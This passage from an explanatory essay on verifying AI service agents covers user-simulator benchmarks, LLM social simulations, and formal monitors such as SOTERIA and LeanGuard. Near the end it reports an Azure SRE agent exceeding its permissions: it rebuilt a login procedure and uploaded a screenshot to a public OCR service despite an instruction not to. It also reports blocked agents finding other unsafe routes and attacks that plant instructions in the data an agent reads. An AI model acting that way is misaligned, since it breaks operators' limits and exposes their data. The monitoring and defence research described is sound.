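|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much information they give, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Simulated users were wordier, more uniform and more cooperative than people. When an agent asked one participant for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns, compared with the participant's eight. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong flight reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three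 bags to that reservation.

Customers who volunteer everything at the start and go along with the agent's mistakes are easier to serve, because the agent never has to notice that something is missing or recover from an argument. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, at rates of up to 77.8%.

However, a simulator can sound unlike a real user and still give roughly the right success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people no more than the rates of the human groups differed from each other. For verification, accurate success rates matter more than stylistic flaws such as too many dashes. The index weights six quite different scores equally, so Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting them separately.

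They also found that the database check often disagreed with the participants. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the failures were probably acceptable solutions that the check didn't recognise. In others, the participant may not have noticed that something had gone wrong, which is the situation P3 is about. The figures don't separate these two cases.

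Agreement also depends on how specific the question is. Sun and colleagues watched 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave their profiles to language models and had the models repeat the tasks. The simulated shoppers matched the people closely on whether to buy at all, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product.

### Errors that cancel out

An average success rate can look right even when a simulator is wrong about most kinds of task. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, therefore measured a calibration error. They sorted tasks into groups by difficulty and calculated

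$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|,$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate in group $i$ and $w_i$ is that group's share of the conversations with people. The table applies the formula to made-up figures for the refund agent.

| Claims | Share of conversations | Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Gap | Share × gap |
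|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 6 |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 6 |
| Easy | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 |
| All | 100% | 57% | 57% | | 12 |

The two overall success rates are identical, but the calibration error is 12 points. A shop that relied on the average would spend its time on hard claims and overlook the problem with medium ones.

Seshadri and colleagues first ran the same agent on all 115 shop tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, with three tasks at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs.

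The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the US participants. That figure isn't comparable with the range from 67.0% to 75.9%, because the 18 tasks include a larger share of hard ones. On the same 18 tasks, the agent's success rate with simulated customers was 50.0%, only about 5 points higher, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

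Chance may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks. An agent can fail five times in a row on a task it would sometimes complete, so it is likely to do better in new trials on tasks selected for having no successes, even with the same simulator. This doesn't explain the result for the 60% group, which was close to the average for all 115 tasks.

The errors differed between groups. Among US participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50.0% was very close to the first group's rate but about 11 points too high for the second. The calibration errors were 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African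 American Vernacular English, and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

The agent in this study was GPT-4o from May 2024, chosen partly because it predates τ-bench and so couldn't have been trained on its tasks. Current agents are far better, so 45.2% is a poor guide to how they would do. The calibration error could also be different with a better agent, which might recover from more of its customers' mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the person in 62.2% of them and the agent in 24.5%. However, the newer GPT-5.2 agent that Zhou and colleagues tested still did up to 14 points better with simulators than with people.

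### Simulators that break their instructions

Even if realism doesn't matter for a particular test, the simulated customer should at least follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked this for seven simulators on 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator broke its instructions at least once.

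The most common breach was giving information too early. Simulators were supposed to wait until the agent asked, but one opened a conversation with its name and phone number. This changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, so the final check hardly detects it. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer had said too much, so it got the same score for doing less of the work the task was supposed to test. In another successful conversation, a simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

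A language model judged whether the simulators had followed their instructions, but it missed some breaches. In phone support, the software's records showed that the simulator had skipped a required action in 54 conversations, and the judge had found nothing wrong in 23 of them.

Jain and Sandhu stress that following instructions is different from resembling a person. Real customers sometimes give their phone number before anyone asks for it. A simulator that never does this represents those customers less accurately, even though it follows its instructions better.

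### Training a better customer

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to act more like a person. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it expressed too much uncertainty, and the share of its messages containing a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

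Developers can also train a model specifically to play people. The four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, well below the best general-purpose model. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions.

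Training a model on relevant conversations can make it play the user much more realistically. Veyret and colleagues, at the telecom company Orange, trained small models on 87,677 real technical-support conversations. Sixteen of their colleagues then compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. They rated the best model's conversations almost as realistic as the real ones, and clearly more realistic than those of GPT-4o-mini, a much larger model without this training.

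However, a classifier trained to tell the best model's conversations from real ones was right 97.7% of the time. It may have relied partly on the support worker's messages, since the same model played both sides. But when the model wrote just one customer message within a real conversation, another classifier was still right 77.9% of the time. Veyret and colleagues suggest that each simulated conversation may be plausible while the overall mix differs from that of real conversations. A person who reads two conversations at a time would not notice this difference, but it matters a great deal to a shop that wants to know what proportion of its customers give up.

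Developers can also judge a simulator by how well the agents trained with it perform. Agents trained with the purpose-built simulator in *MIMESIS* (2026) did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine user models that were not used to train either group. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead compared simulators' ratings of AI assistants with real users' ratings in 909 real conversations. Its trained simulators agreed with the users more closely than models that had only been told to act as users.

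*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether measures of simulator quality can detect faults. The team deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by making it accept broken work, pursue the wrong goal or favour one agent. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults. Three other sets of measures detected five or six, and some of their combined scores rose when the simulator accepted broken work. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had designed them to fill the gaps it found in the others.

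The team then compared six simulators with real users in 351 sessions of work on websites, games, designs and similar projects. The best simulator for ranking agents had an agreement of 0.67 with the ranking from real users, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This means it put 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents in the right order. The MIMESIS simulator came last of the six overall, so a simulator can evidently train agents that do well with other simulators without closely resembling people.

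### A sample is not a bound

Suppose a simulator gave up on claims exactly as often as real customers do, and the shop ran 1,000 simulated conversations with valid claims in which nobody gave up. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is below 5% for any $p$ above about 0.3%. The shop could say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of such customers give up, but this wouldn't establish P3, which requires that they never do. Jeannin and colleagues could cover every permitted flight path by checking the lowest one, but none of the 1,000 simulated conversations is a worst case that covers all the others.

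More conversations would reduce the 0.3%, but they wouldn't reduce the error of an imperfect simulator. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, for any event at all, between its probability with simulated customers and with real ones. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{simulated}} + \delta.$$

If a classifier tested on equal numbers of real and simulated messages is right a fraction $a$ of the time, $\delta$ must be at least $2a-1$. For the Orange model's single messages, $a$ is 0.779, so $\delta$ is at least 0.56. Even if no simulated customer gave up, a $\delta$ that large would not rule out more than half of real customers giving up.

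That is far too pessimistic if the classifier is detecting spelling or punctuation that has nothing to do with refunds. But to show this, the shop would have to compare how often simulated and real customers give up, which requires observing real customers.

Simulated users may also miss rare reactions. Hathidara and colleagues compared simulators with real users in four collections of conversations and found that even the simulators rated most realistic could fail to match the variety of people's vocabulary. If a simulator never produces the customer who takes a request for a photograph as a refusal, more runs won't show how the agent handles that customer. Asking the simulator for unusual customers may expose more failures, but it has the same limit as the generated reactions in Bajcsy and Fisac's game. An agent that recognises a simulated customer might also treat it better than a real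 one.

The design of the tests is an even more basic obstacle for P3. Yao and colleagues write each customer's instructions so that only one final outcome is possible, because the database check wouldn't work otherwise. The simulators that Jain and Sandhu tested were told to continue until they reached their goal, and abandoning it counted as an error. A simulated customer with a cracked kettle who follows such instructions will keep asking for the refund however discouraging the agent's replies are, so the behaviour that P3 is meant to prevent appears only when the simulator malfunctions.

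The shop could instead tell the simulator to give up when the claim becomes too much trouble. The language model would then set that threshold, and models that are more patient and cooperative than people will probably set it higher than people would. If the shop sets the threshold, the test will only reproduce the shop's assumption. The studies with people don't supply the threshold either, because their participants were playing a role and lost nothing if they didn't get a refund.

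The shop can still use a simulator to check what its agent writes. It can run each new version of the agent with thousands of simulated customers and compare every reply with the shop's policy to estimate $q$, the fraction of inaccurate replies in the earlier bound on lost claims, $0.1(1-q)+q$. The estimate will be off if real customers ask different questions, but the shop can correct it later from a sample of real conversations. The shop has to get the other number, the 10% of customers who may give up after an accurate reply, from real customers with broken kettles.

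## Simulated societies and institutions

A simulator that plays one customer at a time leaves out the other people who influence that customer. A customer with a cracked kettle may ask a friend whether the shop gives refunds, read other customers' reviews, or appeal to a supervisor who sometimes bends the rules. Agent-based simulation can include these influences. The modeller programs many simulated individuals, lets them act on one another, and observes what happens to the group. If the results were reliable, a shop could test its refund agent in a simulated town before letting it write to real customers.

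### From fixed rules to language models

The economist Thomas Schelling published one of the first such models in 1971. Simulated households live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The grid can become strongly segregated even if every household would accept a mixed neighbourhood. Anyone can check how Schelling's rule produces this result, but many social scientists doubted that people follow such simple rules.

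With a language model, the modeller can describe each person in words, called a persona, instead of writing a rule. A memory stores past events and adds the relevant ones to the model's next prompt. Interaction rules set who can contact whom, and in what order. An institutional component, such as a market's matching rule, an office's appeals procedure or a platform's feed, turns individual choices into an outcome for everyone.

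The persona in an agent's prompt can determine much of a simulation's result. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) prompts every trader to be self-interested, with no obligation to cooperate. If these traders then behave selfishly, they are following an instruction, and we learn little about how people trade.

### A market with eight traders

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) built a small market in which every trader is a language model. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each trader is given its own value or cost and the public history of earlier rounds, and can trade one unit a round. The total gain is largest when the three highest-value buyers trade with the three lowest-cost sellers, which yields $(100-30)+(90-45)+(70-65)=120$.

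One version is a call market, in which traders submit sealed offers. Suppose the buyers bid 95, 85, 66 and 48 and the sellers ask for 35, 50, 68 and 90. A program pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, so 95 trades with 35 and 85 with 50. The next bid, 66, is below the next ask, 68, so trading stops. The two trades produce a total gain of 95 (60 + 35). The result goes into the public history, and the next round begins.

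Chupilkin kept the traders, values and costs the same and changed only the rules of exchange.

| Rules | How trades happen | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Call market | A program sorts and pairs sealed bids and asks | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction | Traders arrive in random order and accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% |
| Posted offers | Sellers name prices, and each buyer picks one or passes | 66.5% |
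| Posted bids | Buyers name prices, and each seller picks one or passes | 66.2% |
| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs trade if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask | 56.4% |

Part of the loss in bargaining comes from the rules alone, because random pairing may match the buyer who values the good at 100 with the seller whose cost is 85. If every trader named its true value or cost, the average gain over all possible pairings would be 101.25, or 84% of the maximum. The remaining loss, about 28 percentage points, came from what the language models proposed.

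Human traders would also incur the first part of the loss but may not incur the second, which varied greatly between models. In bargaining, Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 81.0% of the possible gain and Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 33.2%. In the continuous double auction, Gemini achieved 35.2% and Claude achieved 81.4%.

### Written rules and unwritten ones

Code defines the call market exactly, so we can prove things about it without knowing who trades. For example, for any set of bids, no buyer pays more than they bid, because the program sets the price midway between a bid and an ask no higher than that bid.

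Some of a refund office's rules are equally exact, such as a 30-day limit on claims or a requirement that a supervisor approve refunds above $100. But the supervisor may waive the limit for a regular customer, and staff may stop asking for photographs in the week before Christmas. Everyone may know which colleague to ask if a claim gets stuck. The written policy contains none of these practices, though whether a customer gets paid may depend on them. A guarantee about appeals would therefore need a behavioural assumption like the one about pilots, for example that the supervisor answers every appeal within 14 days.

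One compromise is to use code for the formal rules and a language model for the discretionary decisions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this for the institutions around AI benchmarks. Exact rules determine benchmark scores, market shares and the behaviour of 51 groups of consumers. Language models play the AI companies, the funders and a regulator, and decide how to invest or when to intervene. Dave and colleagues use the simulation to generate hypotheses and don't claim that it predicts what real institutions will do.

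Simulated workplaces for testing AI agents often leave out informal practice on purpose. The generator in *AutoBuddy* (2026) creates a company's employment histories, roles, projects and access rights. An automatic check then confirms that every request states what its correct answer depends on, such as which document to update. This makes the scoring fair, but it also removes a difficulty that new employees often face, because nobody has told them these things.

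### The case for simulated societies

A real organisation sees only the outcome of the decision it takes, so a call centre that replaces some of its staff with a voice bot never finds out how the same week would have gone without the bot. The simulated call centre in *RehearsalBench* (2026) runs each plan on the same sequence of calls and compares the result with making no change. It assumes the effects of the AI tools and documents those assumptions, so anyone can inspect and dispute them. The benchmark also includes historical cases, in which models forecast the effect of a real change from information available before the change.

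Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, apply the same idea to whole populations. In their notation, $P$ is the population, $E_t$ the environment at step $t$ and $B_t$ the resulting behaviour:

$$B_t = f(P, E_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = g(E_t, B_t).$$

These equations resemble those of a plant model. The function $f$ turns people and circumstances into behaviour, and may be a language model, a hand-written rule or a mixture of the two. The function $g$ updates the environment. To test a policy, a researcher copies the simulation at some step, changes the environment in one copy, and runs both. Because $P$ and $f$ are the same in both copies, any difference between the results is due to the policy or to random variation.

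SocioVerse2 bases its simulations on collections of personas and 21 sources of real-world data. Its seven case studies include segregation in Chicago, drug procurement and estimates of consumer confidence. The economic estimates cover periods after the language model's training data ends. They are a stronger test than reproducing a famous result because the answers couldn't have been in that data.

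*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a description in ordinary language into a working simulation with up to 100,000 simulated people. One round at that size takes about an hour. The team used it to study a game in which players choose how much to contribute to a common fund. In the simulation, a leader's contribution appeared to matter more to followers than the leader's stated intentions, especially when the leader was forced to contribute. An experiment with 120 people confirmed the pattern, with a correlation of 0.915 across conditions.

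That is good evidence that the simulation identified which conditions encourage cooperation. But a correlation doesn't measure whether the amounts are right. If simulated players contributed twice as much as people in every condition, the correlation would still be 1. A guarantee that depends on a threshold, such as a limit on the share of customers who give up, requires accurate amounts.

### AI agents in a simulated market

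Simulation is better justified when the real participants are also AI agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulates a market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has outdoor seating. It searches, asks businesses questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

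The program scores each purchase exactly. A purchase that meets the customer's whole request is worth twice the average price of the items, and one that misses any part of it is worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average, buying a meal that meets the whole request for $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. If the meal comes without the outdoor seating the customer wanted, they are $18 worse off.

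When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers. The total was lower with an ordinary text search, and longer lists of results lowered it further. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from answering quickly as from offering better quality.

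These models are now old, and newer ones may shop better. But the test didn't depend on a theory of human behaviour, because the buyers were the same kind of software that would act in a real market. It exposed a fault that a test of one agent with one seller would have missed. Each customer in the simulation is only a list of requirements, so it can't change its mind, complain or stop using the agent.

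### How researchers check their simulations

When simulated individuals stand for people, someone has to check that they behave like people. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies that used groups of language models to simulate human social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked believable or resembled a familiar social pattern, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. The judges were sometimes the researchers and sometimes another language model.

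About half of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but they often compared the wrong thing. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a new feed would change arguments on a social network. Showing that simulated posts read like real ones doesn't help much, because the effect of the feed depends on who sees a post and how they react. Larooij and Törnberg argue that researchers should validate a simulation for its intended purpose. In the preprint of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they add that most of the studies relied on a single run and that none did the sensitivity analysis needed to judge reliability.

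Validation by judgement has continued since their search ended in March 2025. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) describes a simulated organisation that a language model and four human experts evaluated. The model's ratings were consistent, with an agreement score of 0.88, but a judge can give consistent ratings and still be wrong about how offices work.

Reproducing a known pattern is also weak evidence if the language model's training data described that pattern. Wang and colleagues found that simulated neighbours became culturally more alike while the population as a whole stayed divided, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod had predicted. They gave the simulated people no social theory, but the model's training data may well have included Axelrod's work. The simulation also made similar neighbours more likely to interact, which is a central assumption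 of Axelrod's model.

### The right pattern from the wrong individuals

A direct comparison with people is much more informative. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large cooperation experiment, replacing the human participants with language models. Each player has a fixed set of neighbours and chooses every round whether to cooperate or defect. Two neighbours who cooperate earn 7 points each. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator nothing. If both defect, neither earns anything. The prompts labelled the choices green and brown to make the game harder to recognise.

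The team first tried nine models on a grid of 625 players. The models produced very different levels of cooperation, so the team continued with the one closest to the human results, a version of Llama 4. It reproduced the overall pattern of the human experiment, in which cooperation fell in the early rounds, then levelled off, and was about as common on the grid as on a network where some players had many more neighbours than others.

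The simulated players matched people less well as individuals. On the grid, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation between individuals of 17.0 percentage points. The simulated players averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and included too few determined cooperators and defectors. On the uneven network, the standard deviations were much closer, at 14.8 points for the simulated players and 15.8 for people.

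The simulated players also responded to their neighbours differently from people. A person's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. On the grid, the simulated response differed from the human one by about 40 percentage points after a player had cooperated, and sloped the opposite way after a player had defected. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with ones that chose at random reduced the 40-point difference to about 26 points.

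Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the results with a hypothetical population in which everyone cooperates at random, with a probability equal to the average human cooperation rate. On the uneven network, this population matched the distribution of human cooperation rates better than the language models did. The comparison somewhat favours the random players, because their average came from the human data.

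### Two rules with the same total

A shop might not care whether a simulation gets individuals right if the total is right. This is reasonable as long as nothing changes, but simulated societies are usually built to predict the effects of a change.

Suppose the refund agent asks 1,000 customers with valid claims for a photograph, and 100 of them never reply and lose their refunds. Two quite different rules fit this result:

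- Rule A: every customer has a 10% chance of ignoring any message. Someone who ignores a message gives up unless the agent writes again.
- Rule B: 100 customers never reply to requests, and the other 900 always do.

The shop now considers two changes. It could ask for a photograph, a receipt and a form in three separate messages, or it could keep the single request and send one reminder to anyone who doesn't reply.

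| What the agent does | Claims lost under rule A | Claims lost under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a photograph | 100 | 100 |
| Asks for three things in turn | 271 | 100 |
| Asks for a photograph and sends one reminder | 10 | 100 |

Under rule A, the chance of answering all three messages is $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so 271 customers drop out. A reminder reaches the 100 who were silent, and only 10 of them ignore it. Under rule B, neither change makes a difference, and the only way to help the silent customers is to pay them without requiring a photograph.

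A simulation built on either rule reproduces the known total, so measuring the 10% more precisely wouldn't help the shop choose between the rules. The shop would have to follow individual customers, for example by sending a second request to the 900 who answered the first. About 90 of them would ignore it under rule A and none under rule B. If simulated customers are as alike as the simulated players on the grid, they will behave more like rule A, and the shop may expect too much from reminders.

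A copied simulation like the one in SocioVerse2 doesn't avoid this problem. It shows what the policy would do if $f$ were right, but either rule could be $f$. People may also adopt a new rule because the policy has changed, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

A simulation can also fail without any change in policy. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results survive changes that have nothing to do with the society being simulated. Two language models played ten rounds of a game much like the one above, each with the persona of a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. The team wrote this persona as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table, with the same content each time, and ran each version 30 times.

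GPT-5.2 players cooperated 76 percentage points more often with the prose version than with the bulleted one. The formatting gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have missed the effect, and one who used GPT-5.2 could have reported that the simulated society was cooperative or selfish, depending on the format. Changing how the prompt presented the game's history had only small effects.

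Sensitivity to a simulation's setup isn't always a fault. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 people with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When they gave people slightly more like-minded contacts at the start, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46.2% to 54.2%. Real networks differ in how like-minded people's contacts are, so a researcher would need to measure this before applying the simulation to a particular network. The choice between describing a person in prose or bullets also has to be made, but no such measurement can determine it.

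Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. A researcher looking for ideas needs to test only a few variations of the simulation. A claim about the effects of a policy needs the most testing, across different prompts, models and structures of the simulated society. Predictions used to verify an AI agent need as much testing as policy claims. Passing these tests would still not show that the simulation is accurate, because different models may share an error, such as making simulated customers too wordy.

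### From eight people to thousands

Large simulations are expensive, so researchers often test an idea on a small group first. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, studied when the results carry over. They divide the effect of something like gossip in a population of $N$ into two factors for each route $j$ by which information travels:

$$E(N) = \sum_j q_j(N)\,\Delta_j(N) + \text{interactions}.$$

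Here $q_j$ is how often the information reaches a decision, and $\Delta_j$ is how much it changes the decision when it does. Researchers can often calculate $q_j$ from the program before running it, and can measure $\Delta_j$ by asking the language model to make single decisions.

In a simulation by Wu and Xiao with fixed rules, anyone who was treated badly told four randomly chosen others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions that gossip reached fell from 75% to 1.3%, and the punishment of bad behaviour almost disappeared. Individuals still responded to gossip in the same way, but they rarely heard any. When a public record replaced gossip, information reached about 93% of decisions and the punishment continued. The population at which gossip stops working was proportional to the number of people each report reaches multiplied by how long the report lasts. This held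 when memory was unlimited, but an earlier test with limited memory did not show it.

Language models behaved similarly in a small test. Reports of bad behaviour led to ten punishments in a group of 8 but didn't influence any of 945 decisions in a group of 64. When a report gave only the number of complaints about someone, Wu and Xiao detected no effect of the stated population size on the response, but population size did affect the response when the report also gave the percentage.

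The number of simulated customers could reverse the result of a test of the refund agent. In a town of 50 customers, a few people who tell their friends about a bad reply can warn most of the others, so the shop may appear to have a strong reason to treat everyone well. Among 50,000 customers, the same conversations would reach almost nobody, and it would take something like a public review page to warn most of them.

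Wu and Xiao also found that absolute levels of behaviour were less stable than the direction of an effect. The share of simulated players who gave to a partner they knew nothing about rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name hadn't changed. If a shop matched its simulated town to its customers one week, the town might therefore no longer match them the next, even if the customers' behaviour hadn't changed.

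## Proofs about what the agent may do

Some engineers avoid modelling people by leaving them out of the proof. They assume that customers may write anything and that the language model may propose any action, and they verify only the software that permits or blocks those actions. The result is an action-level guarantee, a proof about which actions an agent can take, but not about how those actions affect people.

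Microsoft put its controls in the same place after a year of running its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Some of the agent's worst failures involved no attacker. When a login token expired during an early test, the agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and got a researcher to complete it. Another time, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the image to a free public online text-recognition service, despite an instruction in its prompt not to. Microsoft concluded that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, so it moved the agent's code into a separate virtual machine that blocks network access by default. A proxy outside that machine adds credentials only to approved requests.

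### A rule about sequences of calls

To prove anything about such controls, we need a precise rule for them to enforce. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write rules as formulas about the log of an agent's tool calls. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown part of it. The refund agent's property P2, that it never issues a refund without looking up the order, has the same form:

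$$\forall c \in \text{Refund}\;\;\exists c' \in \text{Lookup}:\quad c' \prec c \;\wedge\; \text{order}(c') = \text{order}(c).$$

In words, for every refund call $c$ there is a lookup call $c'$ that came earlier and names the same order.

Suppose a customer reports a cracked kettle from order 1042. The agent asks to look up the order, and the monitor permits this because the rule restricts only refunds. The agent then asks to refund $40 on the order. Before the call runs, the monitor searches the log for an earlier lookup of the same order, finds it and allows the refund.

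The customer now writes that a toaster from order 1043 is broken too, and that a manager has already approved the refund. The agent asks to refund $30 on order 1043. The log contains no lookup of 1043, so the monitor blocks the payment and returns the reason. The agent can look up the order and try again.

The proof that P2 always holds is an induction over the log. An empty log satisfies the rule. If the log satisfies it so far, adding any call other than a refund can't break it, and the monitor adds a refund only after finding the matching lookup. The customer's messages and the model's reasoning affect only which call the agent proposes next, and the argument covers every possible proposal. The proof therefore holds even if the customer lies or an attacker has taken over the agent.

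A lookup that returns "no such order" satisfies the formula as written, so the rule should also require that the lookup succeeded. The refund amount needs a rule as well. For this, He and colleagues record where each value came from and require that the amount derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which excludes a figure the model made up.

Blocking calls also can't make an agent do anything, so no monitor of this kind can enforce "the shop eventually pays every valid claim".

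### Checking a policy before use

A real policy may contain dozens of rules and exceptions, and their combined effect is hard to see. A solver can search automatically for a case that breaks a requirement, and a proof assistant can check every step of a proof that no such case exists.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, which runs agents in isolated environments, includes a policy prover. It either shows that the permissions in its model stay within a boundary set by the operator or names a concrete action that exceeds it. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces the method for agents whose permissions change during long tasks. If $N(a)$ means that the new policy permits action $a$, and $B(a)$ that the boundary does, the solver looks for an action that satisfies

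$$N(a) \wedge \neg B(a).$$

Suppose the shop's boundary is $100 per refund, and someone proposes an exception for regular customers. The solver might return "a refund of $150 to a regular customer", which the new policy would allow but the boundary forbids. If the solver proves that no such action exists, the new policy is safe to adopt with respect to this boundary.

In November, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gave as one reason for adopting the policy language Cedar that software can always determine whether one Cedar policy permits more than another. This comparison covers single actions, whereas P2 concerns their order. Another reason was that Cedar offers a path to temporal policies.

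### Guarding a service agent

Blocking a bad call leaves the agent with an unfinished task. Dantas and colleagues report a study of service agents in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The finding comes from only one study, but it made enforcement's effect on task completion a central question.

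He and colleagues designed Soteria to reduce this problem by having the agent plan first. The language model writes a kind of flowchart of tool calls, and Dafny, an automated verifier, checks it before any call runs. Every call must meet the tool's requirements, the plan must not be able to get stuck, and every path must obey the policy. In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight checks the age of the booking but not whether the passenger has already flown. Dafny rejects the plan, and the model has to repair it. During the task, a monitor checks each call against the same rules. If it blocks a call, the agent can look for another route in the plan.

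In tests with four language models on 207 tasks, Soteria had no violations. With the other guardrails, at most 93% of tasks were free of violations. Soteria's perfect score is close to automatic, since its monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. The completion rates are more informative. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | Completed with no guardrail | Completed with no guardrail and no violation | Completed with Soteria |
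|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Online shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The plans evidently helped the agent finish its work in the airline and the shop. On the third group, Soteria reduced the number of tasks completed overall but increased the number completed within the rules. Its advantage isn't always large. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria completed 50.8% and a simpler rule monitor called AgentSpec completed 48.0%, a difference that may be due to chance. Planning is also expensive in long conversations. With Opus, an airline task cost an average of $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail.

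The monitor provides the guarantee, because an agent can depart from a verified plan. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 12 times in 50 airline tasks.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) use a monitor without plans. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and proved that it permits a call only if the formal policy does. LeanGuard denies a call if a record the policy needs is missing. It also handles calls that overlap in time. Suppose a customer paid $40 and has had $25 back, and the agent tries to issue two $15 refunds at almost the same moment. P1 forbids refunding more than the customer paid, so it allows either refund alone but not both. LeanGuard prevents this by recording each call before it runs.

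LeanGuard's threat model includes attackers who plant instructions in the data an agent reads. A planted note saying the customer has already approved a payment has no effect, because the monitor accepts approval only from a separate confirmation screen.

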